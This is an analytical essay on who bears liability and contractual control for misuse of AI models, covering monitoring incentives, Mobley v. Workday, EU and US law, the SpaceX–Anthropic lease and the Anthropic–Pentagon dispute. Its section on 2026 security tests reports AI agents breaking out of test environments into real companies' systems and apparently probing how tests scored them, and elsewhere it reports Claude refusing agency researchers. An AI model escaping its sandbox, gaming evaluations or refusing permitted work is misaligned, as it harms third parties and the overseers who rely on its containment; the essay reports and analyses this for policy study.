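The finding about precautions assumes that courts can tell how much care is enough, which they mostly can't yet do for monitoring AI. A jury would have to decide whether a classifier that misses 5% of scams is good enough, or whether an owner should have connected forty small requests that each looked harmless. Strict liability leaves the owner to decide how much care to take, and the owner knows much more about its systems than a court does. But strict liability for every fraud would make the owner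 pay for harm that no reasonable effort could have stopped. A workable compromise would be strict liability for defects in the model and negligence for failing to supervise customers. Courts could then learn what careful monitoring looks like from the owners that do it well.

### When knowing about misuse creates liability

Some laws make a company liable for its customers' wrongdoing only if it knew about it. A company that monitors its customers can therefore face more liability than one that doesn't, because it is more likely to learn of wrongdoing.

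Suppose 100 of an owner's customers would each do $50,000 of harm if not stopped, and the owner has to pay only for harm it knew about and failed to stop. If it doesn't monitor them, it pays nothing. If it does, it finds 60 of them and stops 50 in time, but acts too slowly on the other ten. Monitoring prevents $2.5 million of harm. But the owner then owes $500,000 on top of the cost of monitoring, so an owner that cares only about money won't monitor.

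Hua and Spier cite earlier work that found European rules give platforms a "perverse incentive" of this kind, because a platform can avoid liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. They compare this with companies that use subcontractors instead of employees to avoid liability. Courts can treat a company that deliberately avoids the facts as if it knew them, but it is hard to prove that a small host did this just because it never built a monitoring system.

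*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the US Supreme Court decided in March 2026, concerned a company that plainly knew about its customers' piracy. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, a huge number of notices that particular customers were sharing pirated music, but Cox kept serving many of them. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the piracy by continuing to serve customers it knew were pirates.

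The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company is not liable for copyright infringement merely because it provides a service to the public and knows that some customers will misuse it. The company has to intend the infringement, which the record companies could show only if Cox had encouraged piracy or offered a service tailored to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other kinds of liability without good reason.

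After this ruling, an internet provider can find out which customers are pirating without increasing its exposure to copyright claims, but it also has much less reason to do anything about them. The Court removed the incentive to avoid knowing by removing most of the liability, which is the wrong solution if the aim is to get companies to supervise.

The Cox ruling is about copyright. It doesn't decide whether a model owner that ignores reports of fraud is negligent under state law, or whether product liability law covers a defective chatbot. Judges may still borrow its reasoning, which fits some owners better than others. A company that rents out chips resembles Cox because it supplies capacity and normally never sees what its customers do with it. A model owner is less like Cox because its model writes the scammer's letters.

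A legislature could solve the problem without removing the liability. It could make owners liable for misuse they knew or should have known about, so that failing to monitor would itself count as negligence. In the example, an owner that didn't monitor would then owe $2.5 million in damages for the 50 customers it could have stopped, instead of nothing. The law could also bar the use of an owner's monitoring as evidence against it if the owner acted promptly on what it found. Together, these rules would give owners a reason to monitor and to act quickly.

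### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are deciding how responsible an AI vendor is for its customers' decisions, and the most important case is about hiring. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many large employers use to manage applications. Every employer rejected him, often within hours. He sued Workday instead of the employers, according to Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*.

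Workday replied that it sells software and is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had given it part of the hiring. Software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants is doing a job that a recruiter used to do. She thought that treating software differently from a human recruiter would gut the laws against discrimination. A vendor that only stores applications would probably face less risk of liability.

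Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose but kept the claims that its tools put some groups at a disadvantage regardless of intent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 nationwide to join the age discrimination claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. In June she refused to dismiss the claims, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on an issue under the age discrimination law.

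The plaintiffs have also asked the judge to certify a class that could include thousands or even millions of applicants, with groups for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has yet decided whether they do. The company says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

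Workday's defence is the simplest version of the operator view, that the employer chose the tool and made the decision. But an employer is badly placed to notice this kind of harm. If the software shortlists 12 of an employer's 50 younger applicants and 8 of its 50 older ones, the difference could easily be chance. If those were the averages across 1,000 employers, the software would have shortlisted 12,000 younger applicants and 8,000 older ones, a gap too large to be chance. Only Workday could see that pattern, provided its customers let it use the data. If the agent theory survives, Workday and similar companies will have a strong reason to look for such patterns.

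The theory could also encourage vendors to do less. A vendor could remove the ranking feature, which would at least end the risk, or keep it and call the ranking a suggestion. Calling it a suggestion would change nothing for an applicant whose employer reads only the top ten names, so courts should consider how employers use the ranking rather than what the vendor calls it.

Applicants also have trouble finding out what happened to them. According to *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), two recent decisions show that an employer can win without the court deciding whether it used AI. The federal government has also stopped pursuing most claims of unintended discrimination since an executive order of April 2025. Private lawsuits can continue, but liability gives a vendor little incentive to supervise if most victims can't discover that the vendor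 was involved.

Even a vendor that loses in court may not bear the cost. Mondaq's guide to AI contracts describes a customer that pays $100,000 a year for a hiring tool under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If applicants sue the customer, its costs could be many times that, but it can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor. Some contracts also require the customer to pay for claims against the vendor. If a court then ordered the vendor to compensate applicants, the vendor could recover the money from the customer and would have little more reason to test its tool than before the lawsuit.

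### Rules in Europe and the United States

Europe has moved further than the United States towards making the company that controls the software pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person hurt by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

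A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The directive takes this defence away if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, either itself or through another company. If a model owner replaces its model in June and the new version gives a user dangerous advice about her medicine, the owner can't escape liability by proving that the version it first sold in March was sound.

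This rule avoids the knowledge problem because the manufacturer's liability depends on what it is able to do. A model owner that could have repaired a dangerous fault gains nothing by not looking for it. The directive also lets a victim claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. The developer of a defective model may therefore have to pay when the start-up that built it into a product can't, which comes close to residual liability.

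However, the directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damage to their property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. Someone who sends her savings to a scammer or loses a job offer because of a biased ranking has no claim under it. A model also isn't necessarily defective because a criminal used it. An operator that only uses a system isn't a manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the system. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove carelessness in cases about AI, but dropped it in 2025.

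The United States has no general federal law that divides liability between the developer of an AI system and the company that uses it. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems and would treat some companies that modify or misuse a system as its developers. For now, most cases depend on ordinary state law, older federal laws like those in Mobley's case, and a few new state laws.

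Under California law, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that somebody else was more to blame, and the court decides how to divide liability.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to divide the duties in advance. It required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about known risks, and deployers had to assess the system's effects and inform the people it affected. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so victims could not use it to claim damages. Legislators postponed it before it took effect, and its terms have been in dispute since. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets out each company's duties but not who pays victims if a company fails in those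 duties and has no money.

### Making whoever controls the risk pay

Several proposals would settle these disputes by making whichever party has the most control pay. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, such as one that logs into a shop and buys groceries for its user. They argue that each risk should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it.

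| Party | What it would answer for |
|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Actions beyond what the user authorised, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, ignoring a user who withdraws permission |
| The platform, such as the shop | Weak login security, blocking certified agents unfairly |
| The account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, misusing a sound one |
| The certifier, an independent body that tests agents | Corrupt or grossly negligent reviews |

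Zhang and Xu acknowledge that neither this table nor any particular liability rule follows from their economic model. They offer the table as a sensible way to divide responsibility, and for accidents it mostly is. If the agent buys 400 cartons of milk when the user asked for four, its provider is far better placed than the shop or the user to prevent the next mistake. Dividing responsibility this way means finding the least-cost avoider for each kind of failure.

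Liability works less well for deliberate misuse. In the table, the account holder is responsible for using a sound agent to break the law, but in these cases the account holder is the fraudster, who may have spent the money or left the country. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents could have to buy insurance or post a bond, but these would cover the provider's own failures. Hay and Spier would have the fraudster pay what he can and another party pay the rest. It would be better to combine the two ideas, so that the party that did wrong pays first and the owner that could have detected and stopped the misuse pays the shortfall.

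A court also has to decide who had control, and the companies will disagree. Workday and the people suing it have argued over that question since 2023. The EU's test is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the company can still update the product. A similar test for supervision could be whether the owner was able to see the misuse and stop it without cutting off other customers. A model owner that sells managed access directly would usually meet that test. The owner of a leased cluster usually would not, and it should be liable only if it ignored a specific report, for example from the police, that its tenant was refusing to act on serious misuse.

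## Whether contract terms control use in practice

Model owners and compute owners can often cut off a customer within minutes, but an owner that does this without the right to may have to pay for the business the customer loses. That right usually comes from a contract, as do other powers, such as inspecting a customer's records or making the customer pay for a lawsuit.

### The clauses that matter for oversight

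| Clause | What it lets an owner do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Point to a rule that the customer accepted | Does little if the rule is vague or nobody can see a breach |
| Audit | Demand records or send in an inspector | Customers resist it, and the owner needs experts to use it |
| Notice | Learn of incidents from the customer, and warn the customer before acting | The customer has to notice the problem and admit it |
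| Suspension | Stop the service at once while it investigates | Innocent users lose the service too |
| Termination | End the relationship | Often slow, and the owner loses the revenue |
| Flow-down | Make the customer impose the same rules on its own customers | The owner usually can't enforce the rules against those customers itself |
| Indemnity | Make the customer cover claims by outsiders | Worth only as much as the customer can pay |
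| Liability cap | Limit what it can owe the customer | Weakens its reason to prevent the harm |

An owner normally uses several of these clauses in turn. Suppose a model owner forbids its customers to refuse loans automatically, and a bank's lending team starts doing so. This breaches the permitted-use clause. The notice clause may require the bank to report the breach, but only if somebody there realises what the lending team has done. If a rejected applicant complains, the model owner can use its audit right to ask for the records. It will probably then give the bank a few weeks to stop, suspend the service if it doesn't, and terminate the contract as a last resort. Without an audit right, a model owner that sells through a cloud provider and never sees the bank's prompts may be unable to investigate the complaint.

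Flow-down clauses get weaker with each layer. If SpaceX, Anthropic and the bank each pass on and enforce a rule 80% of the time, it reaches the bank's customers at full force only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Customers also break rules that they have accepted. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that had violated its usage policy, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's amended prospectus. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, based on the quarterly revenue given in the newsletter. The estimate covers revenue from customers who broke the policy, not just from the breaches, so much of the money may have paid for ordinary work. The breaches could also range from scams to technicalities. Even so, the estimate gives an idea of how much revenue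 an owner might lose by enforcing its terms strictly.

### How caps and indemnities move the cost

In an invented example, the bank pays a model owner $200,000 a year. A defect in the model has a 10% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm to the bank's customers, and the law would make the owner pay for it. The owner could cut the chance to 2% by spending $300,000 a year. This would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, so the work is worth doing.

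| Contract | Owner's bill after an accident | Bank's bill | What the repair saves the owner each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | $5,000,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Owner's liability capped at one year's fees | $200,000 | $4,800,000 | $16,000 |
| Bank indemnifies the owner | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

Only the owner can repair the model, but under the last two contracts it has almost no reason to. The bank could offer to pay for the repair, since under the cap this would save the bank $384,000 a year. But the bank would first have to know about the defect, and it couldn't easily check that the owner had done the work.

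A cap does less damage when many customers face the same defect. If 100 banks had the same contract and the same risk, the repair would save the owner $1.6 million a year, and the owner would pay for it despite the cap. With fewer than 19 such banks, the owner would not pay for it. Capped owners are therefore most likely to neglect problems that affect only a few customers, such as those caused by one bank's unusual use of the model.

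Neither clause binds the victims, who can still sue any company that the law makes liable. An indemnity then determines which company pays. If a start-up with $2 million gave the indemnity, it can't cover a $10 million claim, and the company that the court held liable bears the rest.

Owners and customers could write these clauses so that each pays for what it controls. The owner would accept a much higher liability cap for defects that only it can repair, and the customer's liability for breaking the usage policy would be uncapped. A bank can bargain for such terms, but a dentist who accepts the standard terms online cannot, and she is more likely to bear a cost that she could not have prevented.

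### The SpaceX and Anthropic lease

SpaceX and Anthropic were on bad terms before they signed their lease. In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In May SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The press release did not include this condition, and it was unclear whether the contract did, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*.

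The lease terms that the two companies are known to have filed with the American securities regulator, the SEC, do not contain it. The paragraph on Anthropic in SpaceX's May prospectus, reproduced in Willison (2026), covers the price, the length of the agreements and either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice. The terms in Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), cover the same subjects.

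The agreements are not public. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them, the company answered that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not substantially depend on them. It added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips. Musk's condition could therefore be in the unpublished text or exist only on X.

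The notice periods are easier to establish, though the accounts of them changed during the year.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public prospectus | 20 May | Any time | 90 days later |
| Musk on X | 28 May | After 180 days | About the end of January 2027, counting from 6 May |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus | 1 June | After three months, in about August | About early November 2026 |
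| Anthropic's prospectus | 26 October | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | April 2027 for the first, May or June for the second |

Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight", though it would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" (CNA). Four days later SpaceX amended its prospectus to add the initial three months (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest time the lease could last. The later dates in Anthropic's prospectus came with a bigger deal, after the companies amended their agreements between May and October. The monthly payment is due to rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

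SpaceX's right to end the lease on 90 days' notice gives it a lot of commercial power but is of little use for oversight. Criminals using AI agents have taken over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and ending a lease on three months' notice would not help the victims of such an attack. From January 2027, SpaceX will be able to give notice without a reason. If Musk's condition exists, its only effect after that date will be to let SpaceX act faster.

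Anthropic would struggle to replace a supplier that left suddenly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't easily threaten to leave, because their contracts with Anthropic mostly can't be cancelled except for a serious breach that the other side fails to correct, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). But Anthropic also has about $213.8 billion of arrangements that either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still be terminated, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. SpaceX can therefore leave before much of the new capacity arrives, but carrying out that threat would be expensive because SpaceX would lose its largest customer.

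On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, with the claim that the lease would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

### A vague standard in a competitor's hands

Suppose Musk's condition is in the contract, and a criminal uses Claude to break into a hospital's computers. Anthropic's AI would arguably have harmed people, though perhaps not humanity. Musk could decide that the condition had been broken if Grok needed more chips, or that it hadn't if SpaceX needed the rent. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and thought the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

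A standard this vague would still help in an obvious catastrophe. If agents running on Claude were spreading between data centres, nobody would argue about the meaning of "harm humanity", and SpaceX could cut off the computing power without first working out which clause allowed it. The condition also gives SpaceX a threat it can use in negotiations with Anthropic.

Anthropic can't change its rules to comply, because it doesn't know what would count as a breach. SpaceX would also have trouble finding evidence. It normally can't read what Anthropic's customers type, so it would have to rely on news stories or Anthropic's own published misuse reports. If SpaceX could end the contract because of those reports, Anthropic would have a good reason to stop publishing them.

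A more useful clause would list a few events that would allow SpaceX to act, such as a tenant's failure to respond to a police report of serious misuse. An evaluator both companies had agreed on in advance would decide whether one had happened, and Anthropic would have a short time to correct the problem unless people were in immediate danger. SpaceX would have less freedom to act, but people would be more likely to believe its reasons if it did.

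### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted much clearer rules from Anthropic and later refused to keep them. It began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department's version of the usage policy allowed work that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

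Anthropic could not check whether the Department followed the two restrictions. Since March 2025 the Department had used special models called Claude Gov. Their monitoring gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring couldn't block anything. The court described the restrictions as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically.

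In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Department platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people from it.

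The Department held that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that many other suppliers had never raised them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for this side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on, since commanders can't plan around a tool whose maker may object during an operation.

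Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept by 27 February. The label is for suppliers that might expose government systems to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March.

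### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

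Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She was also unconvinced that the government feared sabotage, partly because it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services a few days before calling the company a danger. By then the government had accepted that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once it was running on the Department's systems. Lin added that the Department was free to buy its AI from anyone.

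On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department of War. The majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act as covering suppliers that mean no harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential Department operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might fail to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

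The evidence is disputed. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Lin's ruling describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to solve the problem.

The appeals court also relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The power to change or withdraw a model is the main reason to have its owner supervise its use, but here that power helped justify excluding an owner. A developer that wants government work could reasonably conclude that it should give up as much control as possible. Seventeen former national security officials similarly warned in a brief supporting Anthropic that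 no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The designation that the court upheld still stands for now, so contractors that use Claude in work for the Department are taking a legal risk.

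The Department has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days for the removal in March. The Department's standard term, "any lawful use", has replaced Anthropic's two restrictions. Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put that term into every contract for AI services.

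A supplier that accepts this term adds no limits beyond those already in law. Whether that is enough depends on whether Amodei is right that the law is out of date. If he is, Congress is the proper body to update it, and a democracy shouldn't have to rely on a software company's terms of service to limit its army. But Congress may take years, and in the meantime a company does not have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

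### Security tests that reached real companies

Security testing in 2026 led to other disputes about responsibility. Developers test how well their models can break into computers, sometimes with outside evaluators, in environments that should have no connection to real systems. In some of these tests, the models reached the systems of real companies.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity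 tests* (2026).

In each case the laboratory owned the model, but outside evaluators ran some of the environments, so the company that knew the model best was not always responsible for containing it. Explanations of what went wrong differ. Anthropic's disclosure concerned misconfigured tests, which suggests that whoever set them up was at fault. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did at Hugging Face and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Both explanations can be true, because a badly sealed test is dangerous only if the model tries to leave it.

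The laboratories did change their own practices. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills.

An ordinary usage policy is little help for a hacking test, because the test needs the model to do what the policy forbids. The agreement between a laboratory and an evaluator has to specify who checks that the environment is sealed, who monitors the test, who can stop it and who warns a victim. The evaluator should normally seal the environment, since it builds the network. But a laboratory that serves the model from its own machines could also look for traffic to real addresses and stop the run. The companies that the models attacked had not signed the agreement, so an indemnity between the laboratory and the evaluator would decide only which of the two paid.

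### Detection, bargaining power and exit

None of the owners in these cases could count on detecting a breach on its own. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, SpaceX can't see Anthropic's, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had identified the attacker. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after reports by journalists. Enforcing a restriction on a customer that keeps its data secret therefore requires another source of evidence. For the Pentagon, that source might have been a government official with the necessary clearance who read the logs and reported only whether anyone had crossed either of the two lines. This would have let someone check compliance with Anthropic's restrictions without giving a supplier access to the Department's operations.

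Bargaining power decided which terms survived, and it depended on more than the contract's value. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The designation threatened far more because it also affected contractors, and Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A start-up that earned half its income from the Pentagon would probably have signed. An owner can insist on such terms only if it can afford to lose the customer, and sometimes also the customers who depend on that customer.

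Ending either of the two big contracts is slow. The lease requires 90 days' notice, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. These delays rightly protect the people who rely on the service, but they also mean that termination can't stop a harm already under way. Only a right to suspend can do that, and it works best when the owner can apply it to one account. The use may also continue after the owner leaves, since the Pentagon can turn to a supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" for a purpose that Anthropic refused.

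These cases can't show how often contracts work. They became public because something went wrong or because the companies were about to sell shares. When a customer reads a usage policy and drops a plan, there is no public record. The lease and the Pentagon dispute both involve Anthropic and depend partly on the tempers of powerful men, so the same clauses might have produced a different result with another landlord or Secretary of War. The lease is still running, the Pentagon case is still in court, and nobody outside the companies has seen the full text of the lease.

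They also provide little evidence about the customers who make up most of the market. When a small firm breaks standard terms on a service that the model owner runs itself, the owner can often see the breach and close the account the same day without negotiating. Contracts probably work best in these cases. Anthropic's 5% to 7% is the closest thing to a measure of how many customers break the rules, but it is one company's estimate about its own customers and combines serious and trivial breaches. Regulators could learn more by requiring large owners to report each year how many customers broke the usage policy, how each breach was discovered and how long the owner took to act.
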